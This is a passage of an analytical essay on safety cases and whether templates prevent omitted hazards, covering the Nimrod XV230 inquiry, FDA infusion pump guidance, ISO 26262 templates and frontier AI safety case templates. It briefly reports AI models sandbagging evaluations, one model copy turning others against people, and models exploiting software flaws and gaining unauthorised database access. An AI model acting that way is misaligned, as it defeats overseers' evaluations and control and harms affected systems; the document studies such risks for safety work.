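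Ladkin agreed that people may accept safety cases for bad reasons, such as being impressed by the amount of paper or by the huge effort of the honest people who produced it. He called this "a bias worthy of a name", but he didn't think it should be called confirmation bias. His objection to the term therefore doesn't answer most of Leveson's concern.

Ladkin's comparison with civil aviation is a stronger reply. He pointed out that assessors in civil aviation receive documents full of arguments and evidence, and probably meet a couple of the people who wrote them. Assessors who review safety cases are in the same position, and some companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both systems. Any psychological effect of reading such documents should therefore be equally common in both. In an earlier message in the *NYTimes* thread, he had asked why civil aviation's designated engineering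 representatives (DERs), engineers whom the US aviation regulator authorises to approve technical data on its behalf, didn't suffer from confirmation bias "in spades".

This is a good argument against the idea that reviewers of safety cases are more biased than other reviewers. It doesn't show that either group is unbiased, and it has little bearing on authors, who search for hazards before there are any documents to assess. Ladkin also relied on his own impressions from decades of teaching logic and from working with six to twelve professional assessors. He had not compared how many hazards each system missed.

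A participant in the *NYTimes* thread who had worked on railway projects said that any regulatory regime is vulnerable to confirmation bias. On his project, the rail authority had prescribed the standard and assigned some of the hazards to his team, and he struggled to find fault with this approach. Peter Wilkinson, who had regulated offshore oil and gas in Britain and later helped to design Australia's offshore regulator, observed in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that prescriptive rules in effect imply that following them ensures safety, and that this is just as hard to prove. Bias is therefore a reason to prefer fixed rules only if those rules make people look harder for hazards. A rule requiring a hazard analysis might do so, because the analysis produces a list of hazards, but a rule requiring a railing of a fixed height would not.

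Wilkinson agreed that the point about bias was important, and said it was why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on challenging safety cases. He thought Leveson had neglected the regulators' role. He also wanted her to quote more from a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety case regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing a safety case. But Vectra reviewed the perceived benefits of safety cases, not counts of hazards found, and a company that had never examined its operations systematically might have benefited from almost any method.

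Ladkin did think regulation could distort judgement in another way. The international standard IEC 61508 lets a developer reuse software that is "proven in use" if there is adequate documentation and the new setting is close enough to the old one. Few people know what counts as adequate or close enough, so developers pressure assessors to accept weak evidence. To fix this, Ladkin and his colleagues had spent nearly four years working to spell out the evidence required. This remedy addresses pressure rather than belief, because an assessor who already knows the evidence is weak can cite a written requirement when refusing it.

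### Greenblatt's doubts about AI companies

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt extended the criticism to AI companies in a 2025 Redwood Research post, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expected that writing a safety case would bias researchers by putting them "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He also thought a company would want the case to make it look as good as possible, and very likely wouldn't stop if its researchers failed to write a good one.

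In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt had explained why he doubted that companies would stop. He gave them less than a 20% chance of making a very strong safety case for AI that outperforms top human experts if they built it within four years. A company that waited until it could make one might wait many years and would lose its place at the frontier. In most such circumstances, Greenblatt did not want even the more responsible companies to wait, because he thought they could use their own AI to reduce the risk from others.

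He also worried that people were designing tests that could support a safety case if the results were good but wouldn't change anyone's actions if they were bad. Such tests could make the published record one-sided even if every researcher were unbiased.

Greenblatt wanted companies to publish risk reports instead of safety cases. These would collect the significant evidence about catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and dangers that the evidence could not rule out. To address bias, the writers would present the strongest arguments for and against risk, and would not have to conclude how large it was. To address conflicts of interest, he wanted outsiders without financial ties to the company to review the report and anything the company had removed from it, and ideally to write it themselves. He was unsure whether outsiders would do much better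 than employees at companies with relatively strong safety teams.

Greenblatt discussed the objection that a risk report asks too little of developers, who should have to show that a system is safe before going ahead. On this view, if evidence is scarce and companies can avoid looking for more, readers will take a finding of "no compelling evidence for risks" as permission to proceed. He agreed that the burden of proof should lie with developers. But he expected companies to respond to a demand for safety cases by writing bad ones, and he doubted that a bad safety case would lead to strong action.

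A reader replied that calling the document a risk report would not give its writers enough incentive to discuss extreme dangers. This objection is persuasive about conflicts of interest, and Greenblatt expected that pressure to play down concerns might remain. It is less persuasive about confirmation bias, because a new question can help writers notice hazards they have missed, even though it does nothing to those who are hiding one.

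Writing a safety case may also help people notice hazards. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer says that thinking about safety cases drew his attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in wide use. For example, one copy of a model might turn against people and then persuade the other copies to do the same. However, Clymer was describing his own thinking, not a document that an employer wanted to publish, and he too preferred risk reports in the near term. Neither his anecdote nor Greenblatt's prediction shows how common the effect is.

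Anthropic has since adopted risk reports, a format that leaves the choice of risks to the developer. Anthropic's Sam Bowman said in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the company had committed to writing these reports for all future models that advance the frontier. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, criticises the 104-page first report for leaving out several risks. The commentator proposed a "Risks Not Considered" section in which Anthropic would explain each exclusion.

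### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The loss of Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 in 2006 is one of the few cases in which an official inquiry has examined in detail how a safety case went wrong. On 2 September, XV230 was on a mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, describes its last minutes. Within 90 seconds of the end of air-to-air refuelling, the crew received two warnings, one of them of fire in the bomb bay. They sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar airfield, but they could not reach the fire, and no automatic system protected that part of the aircraft. Six minutes after the first warning, the Nimrod exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board.

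The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His executive summary also appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a very hot duct. Manufacturers had introduced the danger in three stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, connecting more equipment to it in about 1979 and installing permanent air-to-air refuelling in about 1989.

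New regulations in 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had built and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005.

The danger from the hot duct was in the hazard log as Hazard H73. From there it went wrong in several steps:

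1. BAE did not assess H73 properly, and left it both "Open" (unresolved) and "Unclassified" (without a risk rating). It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the Ministry team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified.
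3. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed employee to the critical meeting. It later signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.
4. The Ministry team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, did not read the reports carefully and signed them off too. It then rated the outstanding hazards itself, and classed H73 as "Tolerable" when, in Haddon-Cave's judgement, it plainly was not.

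Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case had "missed the key dangers", but somebody had recorded the duct in the log, and the failure was largely in assessing it. The log may still have omitted part of the danger. Haddon-Cave held that a careful safety case would also have identified the fire risk from the refuelling equipment, and his summary does not connect that risk with H73.

The organisations involved also left out people who could have helped. Haddon-Cave (2017) notes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that none of the operators or engineers at the Nimrod's home base took part in the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. He thought the rupture of a hot-air duct in another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

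A rule that every hazard in the log must have a rating would have exposed the blanks BAE left. But it cannot reveal that somebody has assessed a hazard badly, as the Ministry team did when it filled in the blank for H73.

In its short *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, available from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE admitted "a number of failings" in how it had applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly. It did not comment there on the finding that it had deliberately withheld information from its customer.

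George Baber, who had led the Ministry team, told the inquest that someone had made a mistake in the hazard assessment. He said that nobody would have passed the aircraft as safe if they had known then what they knew later, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. However, the duct had been in the hazard log all along.

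### Separating bias from the other causes

There is good evidence of bias. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and he thought this had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. This assumption fits even Ladkin's narrow definition of bias, because people already believed the aircraft was safe and believed it more each time it returned. The record was also less reassuring than it looked, since the aircraft had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about half of those years and the air force had been flying its Nimrods much more intensively since the late 1990s.

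BAE's managers must have known that the work was incomplete when they concealed the open hazards, so bias alone does not explain the concealment. A contractor has an obvious interest in appearing to have finished a job, and BAE was also examining a design that it had inherited from its own predecessors. But the managers may have concealed the gaps because they assumed that the Nimrod was safe and the gaps didn't matter. If so, bias about the aircraft made it easier to act on an interest in the contract, and removing either the bias or the interest might have been enough to prevent the neglect of H73.

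Haste also played a part. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had rushed the work and cut corners. His chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* explains that the Ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years while it was repeatedly reorganised. Baber felt "abandoned" by his superiors. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the personal failures of Baber and a colleague, but did not excuse them. A former senior officer told the inquiry that by 2004 people had to control their budgets to advance. This incentive differed from BAE's because it rewarded people for attending to something other than safety, not for declaring the Nimrod safe.

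Incompetence is as well documented as any of these. BAE's work contained many errors of fact, analysis and risk rating. QinetiQ's failure to read the reports needs no psychological explanation, because reviewers cannot be misled by the argument in a document they haven't read. Haddon-Cave described a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

The Nimrod case therefore shows that a listed hazard can go unassessed when several causes act together, but not how much each cause contributed. It is particularly weak evidence for Leveson's claim that the goal of proving safety misleads people. To test that claim, researchers would have to give similar teams the same aircraft and ask some to show that it was safe and others to show that it was unsafe.

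Leveson nevertheless wrote in her slides that the investigation had blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* more mildly calls safety cases a major contributor. Both overstate Haddon-Cave's findings. He blamed the design flaws, the organisations and the poor quality of this safety case, and held that one written with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. He advised the Ministry to keep using safety cases but make them slimmer.

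### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave harshly criticised military safety cases in general. He used "paper safety" to describe a culture in which organisations produce documents at the expense of real safety, and he thought safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people false confidence. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote many of them, often at great length to justify their invoices. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance.

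He called safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies when their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe. He also said they tended to reach the conclusion the customer or designer wanted. The judge Lord Cullen had already heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

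Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that people would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. This is a mild version of reversing the goal, aimed at bias. He also wanted the regulator or the armed services to write them instead of industry, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. That would remove the manufacturer's interest in the result, though the services have their own interest in keeping aircraft flying. The new name did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a later manual for British military aviation, still refers to safety cases, but it has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

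Haddon-Cave found that safety cases written only for compliance tended to follow "the same, repetitive, mechanical format", and that secretaries at consultancy firms had prepared some of them. This gives some reason to doubt that standardising safety cases would prevent omissions.

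## How are templates supposed to prevent omissions?

Supporters of templates want safety cases to look alike, despite Haddon-Cave's complaint. They also want experts to settle much of the content by deciding which claims a developer must support, what evidence each claim needs and how good that evidence has to be. If a developer forgets something, both the developer and a reviewer should then notice the gap.

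### From patterns to templates

The idea goes back to argument patterns, which Tim Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York described in 1997 as a better way to reuse arguments. Engineers were already reusing arguments by copying parts of old safety cases. Wassyng and colleagues list the problems this caused: people copied material that didn't fit, copied it haphazardly, lost the knowledge behind it, couldn't trace where it had come from, and might not understand the argument they were copying.

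A developer who works from patterns still chooses which ones to use and how to join them, so there can be a hazard that none of them covers. Alan Wassyng's group at McMaster University in Canada proposed instead to set out the whole argument in advance, as a template for a class of products. *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2016 book chapter by Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues about machines controlled by software, explains how to derive such a template. Suppose a company writes a complete safety case for an insulin pump, then writes one for a pump that delivers painkillers, changing only what it must. In the template, any branch that appears in only one of the two cases becomes optional, and a description of the required evidence replaces the evidence itself.

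Optional branches come in several kinds. Some insulin pumps have a screen light that drains the battery, and only their developers need the branch about the light. Every pump needs a connector for its tubing, and the developer picks the one branch that matches it. Users may enter glucose readings by hand or have a meter send them, and a pump that allows both needs both branches.

The McMaster group also drew on the computer scientist John Knight, who wanted engineers to develop the safety case together with the system so that the argument would shape the design. The group added acceptance criteria, which specify what must be true of evidence before it counts as support for a claim.

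### Five ways a template could help

The simplest way a template can prevent an omission is by making it visible. The template contains the relevant branch before anyone starts work, so a hazard that nobody assesses leaves a blank, whereas a free-form argument may show no trace of it. Wassyng and colleagues also argue that presenting every item in the same way makes it harder to forget one. But people can still overlook a blank. Before the loss of the Nimrod, people signed off the work without reading it properly, even though Hazard H73 had an obvious blank where its risk rating should have been. Optional branches are another weakness. A developer may leave one out because it doesn't apply or because nobody thought about it, and a reader can't tell which unless the developer has to give a reason. The McMaster group want developers to document every departure from the template, but this doesn't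 cover optional branches, because leaving one out isn't a departure.

A template can also pass lessons from one company to another. If a pump injures someone through a fault that its developer never considered, the committee that maintains the template can add a claim about that fault, and every later developer will have to support it. Regulators have many accident reports to draw on. Without a template, other companies benefit only if they hear about the accident and act on it, and they can rarely learn from each other's safety cases because most are confidential. Sharing lessons this way is the strongest reason to expect fewer omissions of the worst kind, where the developer never thinks of the hazard, though a template can include only hazards that somebody has already met or imagined.

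Acceptance criteria are meant to counter confirmation bias. Suppose a template requires an alarm to wake at least 95 of 100 sleeping volunteers (an invented figure). An engineer who believes in his alarm can't decide that 80 is enough after seeing it wake only 80. Wassyng and colleagues see a "tremendous difference" between setting criteria before a system exists and justifying the evidence afterwards. They knew of no industrial safety case whose developer had tried to define such criteria. Their argument is persuasive about how people judge evidence, which was half of Leveson's concern. It is less persuasive about the other half, the search for hazards, because someone must realize that patients may be asleep before anyone can set a criterion for waking them.

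Templates could help reviewers find problems in safety cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates thousands of medical device submissions every year, and if each safety case has its own structure, a reviewer has to work out how the argument is organized before looking for flaws in it. A reviewer who has read thirty pump cases with the same structure will know which claims tend to have weak evidence, and may notice when another case omits battery failure.

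Finally, people other than the developer write the outline. The McMaster group envisage a committee from industry, universities and regulators, like those that write technical standards, but including specialists in argument, who are scarce. An employee with a conflict of interest, such as a bonus that depends on the launch date, can't quietly drop home use from the scope if the template covers it. But manufacturers would also sit on the committee, and they share an interest in leaving out claims that would cost them all money. Wassyng and colleagues see industry's involvement as an advantage, because companies are more willing to follow rules they helped to write.

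### Four claims about a medical device

The McMaster template for medical devices begins with the claim that the device does what it was designed to do, with a tolerable risk of adverse effects, in its intended environment. In the 2015 version, four smaller claims support it:

- The requirements are correct. They include the necessary safety and security constraints and the needs of the people who operate the device.
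- The device as built adequately meets those requirements, and building it has not added any unmitigated hazards.
- The device is robust to changes that one can reasonably anticipate, and its owners can maintain it without making it less safe, secure or reliable.
- The device stays safe when its hardware malfunctions.

The claims about requirements and implementation would be enough if engineers could build perfect systems. The other claims are needed because devices change and their parts break.

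Wassyng and colleagues also add a box for reasoning, which GSN lacks. The author has to use it to show that the smaller claims, if true, make the larger one true. They say real safety cases almost never include this step. It can expose omissions because an author who has to explain why the smaller claims are sufficient may discover that they aren't.

In the 2016 version of the group's own template, a claim that people will operate the system within its defined assumptions replaces the claim about hardware malfunctions. Developers can still address hardware malfunctions further down, and they could address misuse under the older version, but the change affects what they have to address at the top of the argument. A committee that writes a template therefore makes the same sort of choice as a developer who writes a free-form case, but makes it publicly and for everyone who uses the template.

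### Why the known hazards are not at the top

Most of the safety cases the McMaster group had seen used a branch for each known hazard, as Hawkins's insulin pump case does. The group rejected this structure early on.

The group avoids basing the whole argument on a list of hazards, mainly because nobody can prove the list complete and nothing else in the argument would make up for a gap. The group would rather do the hazard analysis as well as possible and also have another way to keep people safe. Even if nobody thinks of a phone interfering with a pump's electronics, for example, a team that uses the 2015 template must still show that the pump stays safe when its hardware malfunctions. A pump that stops and sounds an alarm whenever its electronics malfunction could protect the patient, whatever the cause.

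People also work around a device that doesn't perform its function, as when staff removed the protective cone from radiation machines. Wassyng and colleagues therefore put the device's function in the top claim alongside its risks.

Hazards also keep appearing during development, and a measure that deals with one may create another, so the template covers hazards in two places. Under the claim about requirements, the developer claims to have identified and mitigated the hazards of the system as a whole. Under the claim about implementation, the developer claims that the implementation "has not added any unmitigated hazards". The group chose this wording because they thought the usual claim, that all hazards have been mitigated, does less to push developers to deal with the hazards they introduce as they work.

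They also suspect that a hazard-by-hazard structure encourages confirmation bias. They note the irony, since hazard analysis is advertised partly as a way to avoid such bias. A likely explanation is that analysts look for danger, but an author who then writes one branch per hazard produces a list of hazards that were successfully handled.

The fuel control example showed that the objection to relying on a list is sound, but the alternative makes it harder to compare the argument with the hazard log. A reviewer can no longer read the hazards from a single row of branches and has to collect them from different parts of the diagram.

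### The infusion pump guidance

The McMaster group used infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids to patients, as their main example because so many had failed. The FDA had received reports of software errors, confusing controls, broken components, dead batteries, silent alarms and wrong doses. Some manufacturers could not identify the problem and reported it as "unknown". Later analysis traced many of the failures to flaws that could have been found during design. In the Federal Register (2014), the US government's official journal, the agency presented safety cases as one way to make pumps safer.

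FDA issued a draft of *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* in April 2010 and the final version in December 2014. FDA's web page still listed the guidance as final in September 2026. The guidance is not binding, so "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. A note at the front now refers manufacturers to separate guidance from June 2023 on how to document software.

FDA names four hazards for the system as a whole:

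- an error in delivering the infusion, such as too much, too little or too late
- the wrong drug
- biological or chemical contamination
- injury, for example from burns, electric shock or air in the bloodstream

It then lists eight sources of hazardous situations, which are the nine classes mentioned earlier with biological and chemical combined into one. A table for each source gives examples and their possible causes, including children, pets or vermin tampering with the pump.

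The tables would have helped with some of the omissions described so far. Radio interference from a mobile phone is in the environmental table, so a developer who had never thought of it would read about it there. FDA also defines the system to include the user, the patient, the surroundings and any device connected to the pump, so a developer could not leave out a fault in a phone app by drawing the boundary around the pump alone. The patient who sleeps through the alarm is a harder case, because the table on use lists background noise, too many nuisance alarms and a muffled speaker as reasons why someone might miss a warning, but not sleep. A developer who thought carefully about that list might add sleep to it, but one in a hurry might just tick off the three reasons given.

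FDA presents the tables as an example of how to do the analysis, not as a complete list, and wants each manufacturer to look for further hazards using recognised techniques, complaints, recall databases and reports on similar pumps. It also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, covering the techniques, procedures and results. When FDA reviews a safety case, it checks the argument against data from pumps already on the market.

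Unlike the McMaster template, FDA's guidance prescribes no format for the argument. It says that a newly developed pump should have its own safety case, and it encourages manufacturers to use existing patterns, provided they check that the patterns fit. It also gives them a lot of help with what to look for, whereas the top of the McMaster template fixes the structure of the argument but names no particular hazard.

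### A buffer overflow

A buffer is a fixed-size area of computer memory. If a program writes more data into a buffer than it can hold, the excess may overwrite whatever is stored next to it. The program may then crash or carry on with corrupted values, and in a pump one of those values could be the dose. Wassyng and colleagues report that buffer overflows in FDA-approved pumps had led to deaths, although commercial tools could easily have detected the errors. They cite a 2007 report about a Baxter pump.

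A free-form safety case can easily omit such an error. Suppose a developer lists overdose as a hazard and traces it to a worn motor and to mistakes by nurses. The developer supports the claim that overdoses are unlikely with hundreds of tests in which the pump delivered the right amount. Everything in the case is true, but the overflow happens only after a sequence of key presses that nobody tried, and the case makes no claim about errors of this kind.

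FDA's software table lists "software runtime error" as a hazard, with buffer overflow among its causes, and the agency recommends a static analysis of all the software in the pump. In static analysis, a tool examines the program's code without running it, so it can find errors that no test has triggered. Wassyng and colleagues set out the argument that results:

- Claim: the software is free from common runtime errors.
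- Argument: static analysis found no unresolved anomalies.
- Evidence: the results of the static analysis.

Because the tool looks for buffer overflows, a developer who has never worried about them is likely to find them. If any anomalies remain, FDA wants to know where each one is, how to correct it, why it could not cause harm and whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere in the code. The manufacturer can still do more, for instance by choosing a programming language that prevents many such errors.

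Buffer overflows suit this approach unusually well because engineers already understood the fault and could buy a reliable way to detect it. For a danger that depends on how people behave at home, a committee could write an equally clear claim but would struggle to name evidence that settles it.

### A template made from a car safety standard

Existing standards already contain much of what a template needs, so a committee can start from them. In *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues converted the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars into a template. McMaster and a Toyota research centre collaborated on the work, and one of its examples is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead.

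ISO 26262 mostly prescribes steps. Engineers define the system, plan the safety work, analyse the hazards, set safety goals and describe how the system will meet them. The researchers turned these steps into an argument by making each one a claim. The result of the last step became the top claim, and each earlier step supported the one after it. Where a result depends on several things, they put the supporting claims side by side. For example, the standard rates a hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often drivers are in the situation where it could happen and how well they could control it. The claim that the rating is correct therefore needs three claims below it, and an engineer who forgets to consider control will leave one of them without support.

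Chowdhury and colleagues also took acceptance criteria from the standard. They go further on completeness than the GSN template for fuel control software, whose author could assume that the list of hazards was correct. Wherever a developer claims to have dealt with all hazards, they also require a claim that the developer made every effort to find more and found none. The developer must support this second claim by showing that the search was thorough, that its results make further hazards unlikely and that the people who did it were competent.

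This gives a reviewer something definite to challenge. But much of the template follows the standard, and many of its claims are that engineers have described, planned or verified something. The McMaster group themselves had argued in 2015 that a good process does not guarantee a good product. A team could describe its cruise control in every way the template requires and still miss how drivers will misuse it.

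### Arguing from the hazard analysis

In *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, Gleirscher and Carlan (2017) proposed a pattern that builds the argument directly on the hazards analysts have found, which is roughly what Wassyng and colleagues advise against. The pattern accommodates three techniques. Fault tree analysis works back from an unwanted event to its causes. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the ways a component can fail and works forward to the consequences. Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, even if every component is working.

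The pattern's three parts divide the argument by type of hazard, retrace how each hazard could come about, and show what the engineers did about it. In one example, the unwanted event is a train departing with its doors open. The fault tree shows that this could happen if the door-position sensor and the additional infrared sensors all failed. The engineers respond with more robust sensors, and the argument has to show that they specified the change, made it and checked that it worked. An ordinary safety case might just cite the whole fault tree as evidence, and a reader would have to search it to find out whether anyone had dealt with that combination of failures.

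Gleirscher and Carlan also expect their pattern to reduce confirmation bias, because the analysts try to show that there are hazards, and their results are used only afterwards to argue that the system is safe. This is close to the remedy associated with Leveson. Their expectation conflicts with the McMaster group's suspicion that arguing hazard by hazard brings the bias back, and neither side has comparative evidence. Both could be partly right. A pattern like this one should stop an author from neglecting a hazard that the analysts found, as happened with the Nimrod's hot duct. It does not help if the analysts missed the hazard, and Gleirscher and Carlan leave the known weaknesses of hazard analysis techniques to other researchers.

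### What researchers have tested

Almost all of these benefits have been argued for rather than demonstrated. Wassyng and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that much work remained to establish whether templates were feasible and effective. A year later they had preliminary results for infusion pumps and early ideas for cars, but still no proof that one template could serve a whole class of products. They also conceded the risk of "mindless compliance", though they expected acceptance criteria to reduce it. FDA's statement that it believed its recommendations would reduce risk was also a prediction.

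Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of ISO 26262 their method could handle. Reversing the order of steps applied to 218 of the standard's 349 core requirements, and putting claims side by side applied to 192 of all 519. They had not yet found a requirement that they could not fit into the template. These figures are good evidence that someone can turn a long standard into an argument, but they don't show how many hazards a developer would find with it.

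Chowdhury's doctoral thesis, *Assurance Case Templates* (2021), came closer to a test. He extended the template with a cybersecurity guide for cars and used it to look for weaknesses in "over-the-air" updates, which carmakers send to vehicles remotely. These updates suit this purpose because no trained technician is present to notice a problem. In one incident, an update to a car's entertainment system made the windscreen display restart repeatedly with bright purple flashes. Chowdhury used the template to identify potential vulnerabilities and guard against them in advance, so a template can at least help its own author find some. Finding out whether it helps other people, or works better than an ordinary security analysis, would require comparing teams with and without it.

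Gleirscher and Carlan tried an early version of their pattern on 18 master's students, who worked in groups of three on car brakes, an aircraft collision avoidance system and train doors. Four of the six groups could use it directly to build an argument from their own analysis. The trial suggests that trained beginners can apply the pattern, but it couldn't have shown whether the pattern keeps people from missing hazards, because the students analysed the hazards before they used it.

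## Which hazards do templates for frontier AI cover?

The US Food and Drug Administration could write detailed hazard tables for infusion pumps because pumps had already failed in so many ways. Frontier AI has a much shorter record of accidents, so the writer of a template has to imagine many of the hazards. The two published templates described below mostly specify how a developer should argue about a hazard, and let the developer choose which hazards to cover. Lists of hazards for frontier AI appear instead in companies' safety policies, a European code of practice and American state law.

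### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute, is an early, detailed example. The template uses CAE notation to set out an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks the skill to significantly increase the risk of cyberattacks, even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose cyberattacks because researchers understood the near-term risk relatively well, and an inability argument because it is the simplest kind.

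The argument runs from a general claim down to test results:

1. Split the overall risk into domains. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. It rests on one safety case for each domain, such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Goemans and colleagues develop only the case on cyberattacks.

2. Split cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Conventional attacks resemble past attacks, so the developer can list them and test for them. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer has to show that it will watch for them after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and be able to take the model offline quickly.

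3. List the risk models. A risk model here is a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. The worked example is a person without technical expertise who uses AI to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI cannot raise this person to the level of a more skilled attacker, such as a "cybersecurity apprentice".

4. Choose tasks that stand in for the real attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver needs hacking skills to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. For each set, the developer decides what score would signal a dangerous level of skill.

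5. Choose how to run the tests. The model may work alone, work with some help from an evaluator, or assist a human volunteer.

6. Report the scores and argue that they reflect what the model can really do. The evaluators must have tried hard enough to bring out its abilities, and the model must not have "sandbagged", or deliberately done badly.

If the scores are low enough, the developer can argue that the AI model cannot do the tasks and so cannot help the novice attack infrastructure. With similar results for the other risk models, the developer can then argue that the AI model poses no unacceptable risk of a conventional cyberattack.

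### Where the developer still decides

For most of these steps, Goemans and colleagues add a claim that the breakdown leaves out nothing important. The support they require for this claim varies a lot.

The split between conventional and novel attacks needs no support, because every attack is one or the other. The "novel" category is the only part of the template that covers attacks nobody has thought of. The developer deals with these attacks only after release, though, so the first sign of one may be real damage. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm could happen faster than the people monitoring the model can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. They also point out that a developer cannot effectively take an open-source model offline, because other people will have copied it.

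The developer has to justify its choice of domains and risk models. For domains, Goemans and colleagues suggest assessments by governments or other outsiders, or established methods of hazard analysis. For risk models, they suggest published work by recognised experts or an outside check of the developer's own analysis. A reviewer can therefore ask for reasons, but has no standard list to check the developer's choices against. The risk models in the template are only illustrations, and many others are possible. For example, five kinds of attacker, six methods and four kinds of target (invented figures) would give 120 combinations.

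To keep the work manageable, Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, meaning those that require the least skill. They reason that a model unable to help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. This inference can fail because an AI model's skills don't always build on one another, and it can be good at one task but poor at another that people find easier. For example, a model might be bad at finding flaws in a power station's software and still write convincing fraudulent emails in forty languages. A careful developer would catch this, because the template allows for a risk model about targeted fraudulent emails. The template is weaker on attacks that AI makes more frequent rather than more skilful, which Goemans and colleagues leave to further research.

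Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose test tasks the model does badly on. The hazard would then have its own branch in the argument and a reassuring score, although nobody had properly assessed it. This gap would be harder to spot than the blank risk rating in the Nimrod's hazard log. They recommend outside validation of the tasks. But they give no evidence for their assumptions that the tasks and their scoring limits are the only things to check about the tests, and that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score.

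Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues leave that decision outside the safety case. They state the limit in words because they thought nobody could yet measure the risk reliably enough to set a number, and they admit that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

The template covers AI that helps human attackers. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called attacks by AI acting on its own speculative, and suggested adding them if the concern became more pressing. The concern has since become more pressing. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. A developer who used the 2024 template today without extending it could produce a well-organised safety case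 that omits a hazard that has already caused incidents.

Goemans and colleagues end by asking how a developer could know that it has identified every relevant risk model. They call such uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

### A wider set of templates

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, set out to provide templates for AI in general instead of for one kind of danger. The team, mostly from Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments. At most a tenth of the studies linked the claims in a safety case to monitoring after release. From this literature they drew up a catalogue of parts that a developer can combine:

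- Claims come in three types. A developer may claim that a system is safe outright or at least as safe as something else, that it is safe within stated limits, or that it is safe because it lacks some ability or permission.
- Arguments come in six types. The developer may argue that layers of safeguards work together, that the system is no worse than what it replaces, that the estimated risk is below a limit, that engineers found and removed the cause of a failure, that the system cannot or will not do the harmful thing, or that it complies with a recognised standard.
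- Evidence comes in seven types: tests and user studies, comparisons with people or other systems, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proof, operating records, and studies of a model's internal workings.

The catalogue could help a developer notice that it has relied on only one type of evidence. It is less useful for noticing missed hazards, because a developer could apply all seven types of evidence to the same narrow danger.

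Lee and colleagues also provide four patterns, each for a problem common with AI. Three of these are for comparing a system with an existing process when nobody knows the right answers, keeping a safety case up to date as the system changes, and handling several numerical safety limits that may conflict.

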